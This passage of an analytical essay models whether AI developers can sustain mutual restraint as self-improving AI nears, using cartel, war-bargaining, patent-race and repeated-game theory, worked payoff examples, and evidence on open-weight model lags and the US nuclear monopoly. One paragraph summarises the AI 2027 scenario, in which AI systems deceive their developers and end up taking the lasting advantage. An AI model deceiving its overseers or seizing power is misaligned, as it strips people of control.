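If the developer's chance of success is 5 percent, it must be about 34 percent confident that restraint will last. The required confidence rises to about 56 percent when the chance of success is 10 percent, and 79 percent when it is 15 percent. At 25 percent, the formula gives a value above 100 percent, so no amount of confidence is enough.

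Uncertainty therefore allows restraint to survive the early rounds, but the developers need more confidence that it will last as the step comes closer. Each also has to guess how confident the other is. A developer that thinks restraint has a 70 percent chance of lasting will hold back at 0.10. If it learns that its rival puts the chance at 50 percent, it should expect the rival to defect and should defect too, even if nothing about the technology has changed.

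### What the example leaves out

The example's most important simplification is that the open race is always worth 10, whether it begins now or three rounds later, and whichever developer is ahead. Both assumptions affect the result.

A later race might be less harmful because safety research would have had more time to catch up. Suppose a race that begins one round later is worth 17 instead of 10. When the chance of success is 0.05, holding back for one more round is worth 3 + 0.9 × 17 = 18.3, slightly more than the 18.05 from defecting. The developers would hold back in that round even though they both knew restraint would collapse in the next.

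However, a developer that tries for the prize and fails may still have gained a lead. If that lead makes the race worth 15 to it, the threshold for defecting falls from 0.20 to 0.15.

A single number for the race's value also does not show how bad losing is. If one developer or the other is sure to win soon, and each is equally likely to, the race is worth the average of the payoffs from winning and losing. With a prize of 100, a race worth 10 means the loser gets −80. If the loser got 0, the race would be worth 50, which is more than permanent restraint, so neither developer would want restraint.

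The example also assumes that both developers know the chance of success, that they cannot hold back partially, and that an attempt endangers only the rival.

### Temptation without escape

Cartels face a milder problem, in which the temptation to cheat rises but the punishment still works. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) studies firms that keep prices high only because each fears retaliation if it cheats. A firm that undercuts the others slightly can take all their customers, which is most profitable when demand is high. The punishment comes later, when demand will on average be ordinary, so it is no more severe for cheating in a boom than at other times.

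Suppose two firms each earn 10 in an ordinary year and 30 in a boom. A firm that cheats gains its rival's share of the current year's profits but loses 20 in later profits. Cheating isn't worth it in an ordinary year, when the gain is 10, but it is in a boom, when the gain is 30. The firms can prevent cheating by cooperating less in the boom, lowering their prices until each earns only 20.

This solution requires intermediate prices. An earlier version of the paper, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), also considers firms that can charge only the monopoly price or the competitive price. When demand is high enough, these firms know the monopoly price cannot last, so each expects the others to charge the competitive price and does the same.

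Booms pass, however, and next year's demand in the model doesn't depend on this year's, so even in a strong boom the firms have future cooperation to protect. A developer's chance of reaching self-improving AI is unlikely to fall back in the same way. Partial restraint also probably wouldn't help AI developers the way lower prices help a cartel. A cheat has less to gain when prices are already low, but two developers that agree to go halfway toward self-improving AI may find the rest of the way easier.

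The evidence on cartels is mixed. Rotemberg and Saloner found support for the theory in the behavior of American railroads in the 1880s, car makers in the 1950s and the cement industry. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a study of manufacturing industries, found little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions. But in industries with high profit margins, prices tended to move against the business cycle, as the theory predicts.

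### Bargains before a shift in power

States have long faced rivals that might soon become too strong to resist. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models two states that bargain over territory. Land makes its owner stronger, so a state that gives up land today is weaker in the next round. In each round, one state proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or starts a destructive war that eliminates one of them.

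If strength changes smoothly with territory, the states never fight. The state making the demands asks each time for the most the other will concede to avoid a war. But if extra land adds enough to a state's strength, a long series of small concessions can leave the weaker state with little or nothing.

The result changes if gaining a piece of territory, such as the far side of a mountain range, brings a sudden jump in strength. Both states would be better off if the state gaining the territory could credibly promise not to exploit its new strength. But it will have every reason to break such a promise later, so the other state may prefer to fight now. The more patient that other state is, the more likely it is to fight, because it gives more weight to what it would lose later.

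*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed that the same mechanism explains several kinds of war. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power in one period is larger than what the states would save by not fighting. For example, if war destroys 20 percent of what is at stake, a very patient state will attack when its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points. If the rise is smaller, the rival can still offer enough to keep the peace.

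Powell also corrected one of Fearon's results. In Fearon's model, even a tiny jump in strength can cause a war between very patient states, because the losses from fighting become negligible compared with an endless stream of later benefits. If war destroys a fixed share of those benefits, a small jump is not enough to cause a war.

How fast the advantage grows therefore matters as well as how large it becomes. If self-improving AI gave one side a lead that grew over several years, the two sides could keep revising their bargain. But if the lead became overwhelming within a few weeks, the other side would have little reason to trust the leader's earlier promise to share the benefits. A state that expected to lose might then attack or sabotage its rival's program as well as race.

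Powell's account of first-strike advantages fits the developers' situation even more closely. In it, a state that keeps negotiating gives up its chance to strike first and leaves that chance to its rival. A developer that holds back when the prize is within reach similarly leaves a rival the chance to take it.

### What a lead is worth

In economists' models of patent races, the value of an open race to each firm depends on who is ahead and by how much. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) considered two firms that each become more likely to make a discovery the longer they have researched it. Only the first to make the discovery gets the patent, and both would expect to lose money if they raced to the end.

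If the follower can never overtake the leader, any head start, however small, makes it give up. The leader will be the first to reach the point where finishing the race is profitable even against a competitor. Both firms know the follower would then have to quit, so it quits at once.

The follower has a reason to stay in the race if it might overtake the leader. This can happen when research has two stages and the follower may finish the first stage sooner, or when the firms learn about each other's research only after a delay. Close rivals then compete hard, and the follower drops out only after falling far behind. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) likewise found that the leader makes more effort than the follower, and that effort increases as the gap narrows.

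Experiments support this only in part. *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* tested the Harris and Vickers model in the laboratory and found that tied competitors invested more near the end, but leaders did not invest more than followers who were reasonably close. A more recent experiment, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), found that average effort was highest when the players were tied.

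If AI developers behave similarly, an open race between equals would be the most intense and probably the most expensive, so evenly matched rivals have more reason to avoid one. But patent-race models cannot show whether restraint would hold. Fudenberg and his co-authors deliberately rule out cooperation through repetition by assuming that a firm that stops its research must leave the race for good, so two firms in their model cannot pause together and threaten to resume if either cheats.

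### Repetition and the prize in models of AI

In Root's model of the United States and China, competition intensifies with repetition, with preemptive strikes, and with "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might make possible. In Axelrod's account, repetition should help cooperation. The worked example suggests one reason it might not: a lasting advantage, like lasting cooperation, becomes more valuable when there are more rounds.

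*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reaches a more hopeful result. It criticizes many models of arms and technology races for being static and having a finite endpoint that the players know. Such models cannot show whether the threat of mutual defection would sustain an agreement. Repeated-game models can, but they usually leave out the weapons or knowledge that each side builds up over time.

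In Stafford and Trager's own model, two states build up AI knowledge through research, and the first to reach an unknown threshold discovers "transformative AI". In every later period the winner benefits and the loser is harmed, and neither can make any further moves. Before the threshold, the states can keep a bargain in which the trailing state stops its research and the leader shares its older discoveries. The bargain is sustained by a grim trigger, meaning that the race begins if either state breaks the agreement.

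Every new discovery has the same chance of being the decisive one, so there is no known last round from which the bargain could unravel and, unlike in the worked example, no round in which the temptation is known to become too great. The state that is behind also remains able to resume racing, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. Regular payments would work less well because the leader would stop paying once it was far enough ahead, and the other state, expecting this, would refuse the deal at the start.

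The bargain also depends on the size of the gap. In one case Stafford and Trager calculate, it holds when the leader is two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the state behind would rather race, and with a lead of three or more, the leader would rather stop sharing. High stakes can help in this model, because they give the leader more to lose if the other state starts racing again. But the bargain requires one state to let the other win. Stafford and Trager note that China has declared its aim to lead the world in AI by 2030, and that a US national commission has written that the United States must win the competition.

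## Whether the advantage would be permanent

Stafford and Trager's model and the worked example assume that the winner's advantage lasts forever. A winner that could later lose its position would still have to consider how its rivals might treat it afterward, so some of the fear that sustains restraint would remain.

### A lead, dominance, and dominance that lasts

A lead means having better systems than a rival, perhaps by only a few months. A decisive strategic advantage is much larger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2014 as enough technological and other superiority to achieve "complete world domination". *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, starts from his definition. Even a decisive advantage can be temporary. A state that could overwhelm its rivals this year but doesn't may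 be unable to in three years. A state can disregard future retaliation only if its advantage is large enough to make retaliation harmless and stays that large.

In the worked example, the case for defecting depends heavily on how long the winner's advantage lasts. Suppose the winner collects its 10 points per round only until the rival catches up, and then the open race begins. If the rival catches up after two rounds, even a developer that is certain to win has no reason to defect. If the advantage lasts five rounds, a developer has reason to defect once its chance of success exceeds 48 percent. If the advantage lasts forever, that threshold drops to 20 percent.

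For the advantage to be permanent, self-improvement must widen the lead, the wider lead must turn into economic or military power, and that power must stop everyone else from catching up. Someone who gave each step an even chance, assuming the earlier ones happened, would put the chance of permanence at one in eight.

### How self-improvement could widen a lead

Once AI systems do the research, whether progress keeps speeding up depends on how fast new ideas get harder to find. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) measures this with a number called r, which is how many times output doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling comes faster than the last. The paper puts r for AI software at around 1 or slightly higher, and gives about a 50 percent chance that software improvements alone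 could sustain acceleration. It gives 65 percent for improvements in chip technology alone and 80 percent for robots building more chip factories. All three estimates assume that people do nothing to slow progress.

More recent estimates for software are somewhat higher. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else interfered, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half of full automation.

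Accelerating AI progress would widen a lead even if the follower accelerated too. Suppose the follower travels the same path as the leader, three months behind. At today's pace, that delay amounts to three months of progress. Once the leader is moving ten times as fast, the same delay amounts to two and a half years of progress at today's pace. But Davidson and colleagues expect acceleration to end as AI approaches physical limits, and the follower would then catch up. The lead would therefore be temporary unless the leader used it to stop the follower.

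The main objection to rapid acceleration is that researchers, human or artificial, need computing power to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on how four AI companies divided their spending between staff and computing power from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, more researchers can make up for scarce computing power and an intelligence explosion driven by software alone is plausible, but if it is below 1, a shortage of computing power limits research however many AI researchers a company runs.

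Their first model gives an estimate of 2.58, well above 1. Their second assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, and gives an estimate indistinguishable from zero, which means that extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments. The data can't settle which model is right, because there are only 27 observations and the figures for how much computing power each company spent on research are rough guesses. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists further possible bottlenecks, including research tasks that still need people and the computing power needed to train new models and run the AI researchers.

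A lead could still last even if progress is slow. If computing power is the bottleneck, the side with more chips can run more experiments and keep finding better methods. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, argues that an advantage in computing power compounds this way into a durable lead. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. A bottleneck in computing power would therefore make a slow victory more plausible, though a sudden one less so.

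### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, provide the best public evidence on how quickly others can catch up with a leading developer. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the group's similar estimates, including Barry's estimate for hacking skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that models can complete, and *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public tests with results on tests whose questions are secret.

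| Comparison with the best closed models | Open-weight models' lag |
|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, from China, December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| Best American open-weight model, December 2026 (Raschka) | 177 days |
| Average for general capability, January–May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Length of tasks, September 2026 (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| Hacking skills, October 2026 (Barry) | 6–7 months |
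| Secret tests, undated (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months |

The leading closed models are closer to each other. In a September 2026 ranking that Mozilla reproduces, the top four models were closed and the best open model was three points behind the leader, so the top four were within three points of one another.

The gap between American and Chinese developers is harder to measure. Anthropic says that Chinese companies increasingly keep their best models closed, and it estimates that American systems are at least several months ahead. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a rival's model).

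So far, no one has established a permanent lead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a forecast Anthropic gave investors in 2023 that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. Yet in December 2026, a freely downloadable Chinese model matched what the best public American model could do three months earlier. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticizes the "Durable Lead Assumption", the belief that a temporary advantage in speed becomes a permanent strategic position. It argues that better methods quickly make earlier results cheaper to reproduce.

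These figures are weaker evidence about what happens after the step. They come from years when people still directed most of the research, and a three-month lag matters much more if progress becomes ten times as fast. They also compare only public models. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones, and a developer that had automated its research might have good reason not to release the result.

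### From better models to power

Cyberattacks are the quickest way to turn a better model into power, because software needs no new factories. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. Anthropic expects a government to deploy a new AI capability within weeks. Aschenbrenner has argued that the advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents.

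The economic route would be slower but would not require an attack. Today, two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. Forethought argues that once AI and robots can do most work, output can buy more labor, which produces more output, so larger economies may grow faster than smaller ones. Suppose one trading bloc starts with 60 percent of world output and grows at 6 percent a year, while the other starts with 40 percent and grows at 4 percent. If each bloc's growth rate rises in proportion to its output, as in Forethought's simple growth equation, the larger bloc has 69 percent of the total after ten years, 86 percent after fifteen and 98 percent after sixteen and a half. (The equation reaches infinity soon after that, which no real economy could do.)

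The larger bloc must start with more than half of world output, because otherwise the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States produces about a quarter, but Forethought thinks a lead in AI could plausibly raise its share above half, and the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

A single company would find this much harder. Even if it acquired $1 trillion of factories and robots, it would have to double them every month for nine months to overtake the roughly $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. Forethought thinks that is unlikely to happen soon after AI reaches human level.

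Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that better AI turns into power so quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods from the products that companies build with them and from the adoption of those products. They argue that adoption takes decades because organizations have to change how they work and high-stakes uses require caution. If they are right, a country with the best model would gain little until its hospitals, factories and armed forces had reorganized around it, and a slower rival could use that time to catch up.

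Their argument is strongest for the economy and weakest for hacking. But an attacker has to leave the rival unable to hit back, which takes more than breaking into some systems. *Against racing to AGI* points out that an AI able to overwhelm opponents who have today's systems may not overwhelm opponents who are only slightly behind. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that trails by six to seven months in hacking, could turn newly published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. A follower with a model like that can still do a lot of damage. Nuclear retaliation is even harder to rule out, as Fearon argues.

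### Keeping everyone else behind

Even a country that had become much richer and stronger would have to prevent its rivals from copying it. Forethought considers the risk of copying the most serious objection to its argument. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, which improved its answers by reasoning for longer, the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. Anyone who sells access to a model also gives rivals outputs to train on. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American companies would profit from having their AI systems teach manufacturers abroad. If those systems showed German manufacturers how to build better robots, for example, Germany would have the robots. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

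Rivals can also steal the model itself. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, Chinese spies steal the leading American company's model early in 2027. China remains behind because it has less computing power, but only by a few months. When the Americans find signs that their newest system is deceiving them, some argue for continuing because China is so close. In the ending where they continue, the AI systems gain the lasting advantage instead of either country.

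Stealing the leader's secrets might become harder once AI can improve itself. If AI systems did all the research, few people would know any secrets, and a much more capable AI could guard its own computers better. But this would protect only what the leader keeps to itself, and keeping a technology off the market means giving up much of the income from it.

A temporary advantage could become permanent if the leader used it to take something others cannot get back. Forethought's example is space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country had 90 percent of world output for a while but did nothing further, its progress would eventually slow and others would catch up. But if it used that time to claim 90 percent of the solar system's resources, its rivals could match its technology and still remain far poorer.

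That argument deliberately leaves out military intervention, which is a large omission. Chan and colleagues note that the prospect of a decisive advantage could push rivals to threaten or take preemptive action. The leader must therefore get through a period when its lead is large enough to alarm others but too small to protect it from them. A company faces the same problem with its own government, which could use the police against it.

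### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, from the summer of 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949. Many American officials had expected the monopoly to last longer. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to twenty years. In July 1949, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the leading science administrators of the war, had come much closer in 1944, when they predicted a lead of three or four years.

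Groves counted partly on a uranium shortage. The United States and Britain were buying up the world's known supplies of high-grade ore, and he believed the Soviet Union had little of its own. But the Soviets found enough in central Europe and at home. Spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs also gave them the design of the Nagasaki bomb, which their first bomb copied. The bombing of Hiroshima had already shown publicly that such a weapon worked.

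The monopoly did not give the United States dominance either. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946 and blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when the United States had only about fifty bombs. In May 1949, a military committee under General Hubert Harmon concluded that a planned atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent but would not by itself force a surrender. Some people in the West argued for using or threatening force before the Soviets had their own bomb. The American government chose not to, so nobody knows whether it could have made its monopoly permanent.

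The Soviet case is a reason to doubt confident forecasts of a lasting lead, but AI differs from the bomb in two ways that favor the leader. AI could help design better AI, whereas four years of monopoly on the bomb did not make American physicists many times more productive. Advanced chips are also much harder to obtain than uranium ore, because making them requires machines and skills that only a few companies have. But a thief who reaches a model can copy it in minutes, while the Soviets still had to build reactors and factories after they had the bomb's design.

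### Believing in permanence

Even a modest belief that the winner's advantage would be permanent can be enough to make a developer break an agreement on restraint. In the worked example, a developer expects the advantage either to last forever or to end after two rounds. If it thinks the chance of permanence is one in eight, it will defect once its chance of success exceeds 68 percent. If it thinks the chance is one in two, the threshold falls to 33 percent. A developer that defects because it is wrong about permanence still breaks the agreement, and is then in an open race like everyone else.

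Even a government that considered every AI lead temporary would have to expect defection from a rival that believed in a permanent one. Public statements encourage that belief. Whitfill and Wu quote Amodei's view that, because AI can help make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage." In its 2026 paper, Anthropic rejects the idea that the competition has a finish line, but it also tells American policymakers that they may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months and that the opportunity may not last long. Officials in Beijing could easily read that as a reason to hurry.

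*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* represents the winner's advantage as a number from 0, where winning brings no advantage, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The number depends partly on how hostile the two sides are, since a hostile winner is more likely to use its lead against the loser. Worse relations could therefore make both sides keener to race, even if neither the technology nor their knowledge of it had changed.

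### Many thresholds instead of one

Self-improvement may arrive in stages rather than in the single decisive step described in the endgame argument. AI systems might take over programming first, then choosing experiments, then designing chips, and finally building chip factories. The three feedback loops that Davidson and colleagues describe could start years apart. Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as hacking or mathematics long before it becomes superhuman in general.

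If each of these thresholds brings an advantage that rivals can still overcome, a developer that defects at one will face the same rivals at the next, so the threat of retaliation still does something to deter defection. Developers also can't reason backward from the last round, because they can't tell which threshold comes last. In 2023, Anthropic in effect forecast that the models of 2025 and 2026 would be the last threshold, but followers were still catching up at the end of 2026.

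Partial thresholds don't make restraint safe, however. A developer could lose a little ground at each threshold, like the state in Fearon's model that gives up its land in small pieces. Its threat to resume racing could eventually stop worrying anyone, without the developer noticing when this happened.

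## Unknown ends and unknown opponents

Developers who can't tell which threshold comes last don't know how long their game will be. The backward-induction proof assumes that they do know, and that each knows the other is rational. Game theorists have relaxed both assumptions, partly because people in experiments often cooperate for much of a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some kinds of doubt sustain restraint almost to the end, while others don't help or make it collapse sooner.

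### When the end comes at random

Suppose that after every round there is the same chance that the game ends for good, for a reason neither developer controls. This only lowers the discount factor. If a discount factor of 0.9 reflects patience alone, the developers in the worked example will restrain themselves as long as the chance of an ending is no more than 44 percent per round, because 0.9 × 0.56 is just above the threshold of 0.5. They can't reason back from the last round because they don't know which round it will be.

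But a random end doesn't prevent unraveling if the latest possible end date is common knowledge. Suppose both developers know that the game will stop within the next 20 rounds, and that each round is equally likely to be the last. They will both defect in round 20 if they reach it, so restraint unravels from there, just as if they had known the exact length. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this observation to the philosopher Gregory Kavka.

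Reasoning backward from the end need not rule out cooperation, even though every relationship ends eventually. A shopkeeper and a customer know they will never do business a trillion times. But to reason backward, each would have to work out the day on which their future dealings become too unlikely to matter, and believe that the other had worked out the same day. A forecast that self-improving AI will arrive before 2100 also sets a latest date, but it is too remote for anyone to plan around.

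Cooperation can also unravel when there is no last possible round. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the chance of another round starts near 1 and falls toward one half without ever reaching it. Mutual cooperation brings each player 2 points per round, mutual defection brings 0, and a lone defector gets either 4 or 5. As the chance of another round nears one half, the expected value of lasting cooperation falls toward 2 + 1 + ½ + …, or 4 points. A payoff of 4 for defecting therefore never beats cooperation, but a payoff of 5 does from some round onward, and cooperation unravels from there back to the first round, however slowly the chance falls.

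The AI developers' payoffs are at the boundary of the case where cooperation fails. Subtracting 1 from each payoff leaves 2 for mutual restraint and 4 for lone defection. Any prize added to the 4 would push the developers into that case, even with the game's timing unchanged.

### Almost knowing the end

*Cooperation in repeated games* (1999), by the game theorist Abraham Neyman, shows that players need very little doubt about a finite game's length to sustain cooperation. They can know the length to within a few rounds, and an earlier version, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, narrows this to a single round. They can also be almost certain of the exact length, know that the other knows it, and so on for many layers, as long as there are fewer layers than rounds. For example, backward induction to the first round of a game of about 1,000 rounds would need 999 layers of knowledge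 about each other's knowledge, but the players might have only ten, along with a 99 percent chance of knowing the exact length.

*Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012) illustrates the mechanism with an experiment in which two players each receive a number. One number is the true number of rounds and the other is five too low, but neither player knows who has the true one.

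Suppose the game lasts 25 rounds, the developer's number is 25 and its rival's is 20. The developer thinks the game might last 25 or 30 rounds. If it lasts 30, the rival's number must be 30, and a rival with that number would think the game might last 35 rounds. A player with the number 35 would think 40 rounds possible, and so on. Both players know the game will be over by round 30, but they have no commonly known last round from which to reason backward.

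With the usual payoffs, no discounting and an even chance that each number is the true one, both sides can restrain themselves through round 24 of a 25-round game. Once round 21 begins, the rival knows that the game will last 25 rounds, and it will defect in the last. The developer still thinks in round 25 that there may be five more rounds. If it restrains itself, it loses 1 point if there aren't, but gets 20 points from then on instead of 10 if there are, so it chooses restraint. The rival can expect this in round 24, so it restrains itself too, because waiting a round to defect will bring it 8 points over the two rounds, while defecting at once would bring 6. Mutual defection throughout is also an equilibrium, so uncertainty about the game's length makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it.

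In *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, Salmi (2024) studies partners who each know privately when they will leave. A partner who plans to leave after the next round expects the other to stay longer and to be counting on further cooperation, and so benefits from maintaining that belief for one more round. But if the two departure dates are very likely to be the same, each partner suspects that the other is also about to defect. When cooperating gives the other partner three times what the cooperator gives up, a simple trigger strategy fails once the chance of a shared date reaches one half.

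Even then, partners who expect to meet for a long time can cooperate until the last stretch of the game, when each starts to defect with some probability. A partner who keeps cooperating through this stretch is more likely to have a later departure date, so continued cooperation restores some confidence in the next round. Salmi finds that the same method works when one event ends the game for everybody, such as a company's bankruptcy, which its workers may or may not have seen coming.

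### Not knowing which move wins

In these models, the players don't know when something will happen to them. An AI developer also doesn't know which of its own training runs would win the prize. This second uncertainty also means that no one knows which round is the last, but it makes the developer more tempted to defect in every round, because any run might win.

In the worked example, restraint fails once the chance of an outside event ending the game exceeds 44 percent each round. If defection itself can win a prize worth 100 points, restraint fails once the chance of winning exceeds 20 percent.

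Being unsure of that chance doesn't help cooperation either. Suppose a developer thinks the chance is equally likely to be 5 percent or 40 percent. The value of defecting depends only on the average, which is 22.5 percent, so the developer defects. If it had known the chance was 5 percent, it would have held back.

Self-improving AI involves both kinds of doubt. The timing is partly outside any one developer's control, because the technology advances whatever that developer does, but somebody still has to take the step. Each developer can observe its own progress directly but must judge its rival's mostly from the outside, which resembles Salmi's model. Their estimates are probably also closely related, because they use similar chips and methods and their best models are only months apart.

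Salmi suspects that cooperation may fail if the players' end dates become more synchronized over time, or if players learn each other's dates by waiting. AI developers probably do learn by waiting, because each new model and each published measurement, such as Anthropic's training-speed test, gives rivals some evidence of how far research has come. Doubt about the date is therefore likely to protect restraint best while the step is still years away, and there may be little doubt left in the last few months, when the temptation is greatest.

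Secrecy therefore has a benefit, even though it makes defections slower to detect. If a developer hides how close it is to the step, its rival has less reason to expect imminent defection. Salmi recommends that organizations facing major changes tell each worker privately, because a public announcement makes the end common knowledge. A regulator that learned the step was near would face the same choice, although it might need to warn the public for other reasons.

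### Players who settle for nearly the best

Cooperation can survive even a commonly known last round if each player settles for a payoff close to the best it could get given what the others do. Radner (1980), in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*, studied firms that behave this way. If the industry lasts long enough relative to the number of firms, they can keep a cartel going for any given length of time. If there are many firms and the industry is short-lived, the outcome is close to ordinary competition.

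If two developers plan to restrain themselves in all 100 rounds of a game without discounting, each will collect 300 points by keeping to the plan. The most either could get by departing from it is 302, by defecting in round 100. A developer that doesn't care about differences of less than 1 percent will keep to the plan to the end.

The weakness of this result is that it compares the gain from defecting with the payoff from the whole game. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, point out that a gain can look tiny at the start of the game and large when it arrives. In round 100, a player chooses between 5 points and 3. Cooperation in the paper's finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma unravels completely if players must come close to their best response each time they decide, and are willing to give up less than the full gain from defecting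 once.

A prize for defecting makes the problem much worse. If defecting in round 100 also wins 100 points, the developer can get 402 points instead of 300, so to keep cooperating it would have to be content with three-quarters of what it could get. With a prize of 1,000 points, it would have to accept less than a quarter. Discounting makes the prize matter little while it is far away. To a developer with a discount factor of 0.9, a prize of 100 points is worth less than a hundredth of a point when it is 100 rounds away, but about 35 points when it is ten rounds away. A company could sincerely consider the prize too remote to think about, then change its mind a few years later without any change in its preferences.

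Benoît and Krishna discuss a version in which players ignore a fixed total loss instead of a small average one. If the players can also cooperate by degrees, even a very small tolerance is enough to sustain cooperation in a long game. Near the end they cooperate only slightly, so the gain from defecting stays within the tolerance. The threat of losing this slight cooperation supports a little more in earlier rounds, and so on back to full cooperation. Developers could use this method only if the last small step toward self-improving AI brought a small gain, whereas the endgame argument assumes a large one.

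### A rival who might be a reciprocator

Players who know which round is last and want to maximize their own score can still keep cooperating if they are unsure about their opponent. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) suppose that one player might be committed to tit for tat. Even a small chance of this gives a selfish player a reason to act as if it were committed too.

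A five-round game shows how this works. The payoffs are the usual ones, without discounting, and both sides know that the developer is selfish. The developer thinks its rival is equally likely to be selfish or a committed reciprocator. To keep the arithmetic short, the reciprocator uses the grim trigger instead of tit for tat, so it restrains itself until the developer defects and then defects in every later round.

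| Round | Committed rival | Selfish rival | Developer | Later points a selfish rival loses if it defects now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restrains | Restrains | Restrains | 8 |
| 2 | Restrains | Restrains | Restrains | 6 |
| 3 | Restrains | Restrains | Restrains | 4 |
| 4 | Restrains | Defects | Restrains | 0 |
| 5 | Restrains | Defects | Defects | 0 |

The developer defects in round 5 whichever kind of rival it faces, so a selfish rival gains nothing by pretending to be committed in round 4, and defects then. Defecting in round 3 would gain it 2 points at once, but would also reveal that it was selfish, because a committed rival never defects first. Both would then defect in the last two rounds, and the rival would get 2 points from those rounds instead of 6. It therefore does better to cooperate in round 3, as a committed rival would.

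The developer knows that its rival may be selfish and only imitating a committed one. If the developer restrains itself in round 4, it collects 8 points over the last two rounds against a committed rival and 1 against a selfish one, an average of 4.5. If it defects in round 4, it collects 6 against a committed rival and 2 against a selfish one, an average of 4. In round 3, restraint yields an average of 7.5 points over the remaining rounds and defection yields 7, and the margin is wider in the first two rounds. A selfish rival ends with 15 points and the developer expects 13.5. Each would have collected 5 if restraint had unraveled.

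An even chance is a strong suspicion. If the chance were below three in seven, or about 43 percent, the developer would defect in round 3, and this pattern would break down. The 1982 paper showed that a much weaker suspicion is enough if the game is long.

Kreps and colleagues assume a probability q that the rival is committed to tit for tat. With n rounds left, they count only points above the 1 per round that mutual defection brings.

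1. A selfish rival that gives itself away gains at most 4 points in that round. After that, both sides know it is selfish, and the remaining rounds unravel.
2. The developer can restrain itself until the rival defects. This gains 2 points per round against tit for tat and loses at most 1 point against a selfish rival, so the developer can expect at least 2qn − 1. If it has just defected itself, it may first have to spend a round making up for that, which lowers the minimum to 2q(n − 1) − 2.
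3. A selfish rival that copies the developer's moves finishes at most 5 points behind it. The rival can therefore expect at least 2q(n − 1) − 7.
4. If the rival keeps up the imitation this round, it loses at most 1 point now and has n − 1 rounds left. Imitation is therefore worth at least 2q(n − 2) − 8, which is more than the 4 points from giving itself away if n is greater than 6/q + 2.

With a 10 percent suspicion, a selfish rival will certainly imitate tit for tat while more than 62 rounds remain. With a 1 percent suspicion, the threshold rises to 602 rounds. Neither threshold depends on the length of the game, so in a game of 1,000 rounds, a 10 percent suspicion sustains the imitation for at least the first 938.

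The guarantee is much less impressive for AI developers, because 62 rounds would take more than fifteen years at four rounds a year. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are loose, and the five-round game shows that stronger suspicions can work in far fewer rounds. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model directly and found that it predicted people's behavior well.

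### Which suspicions help

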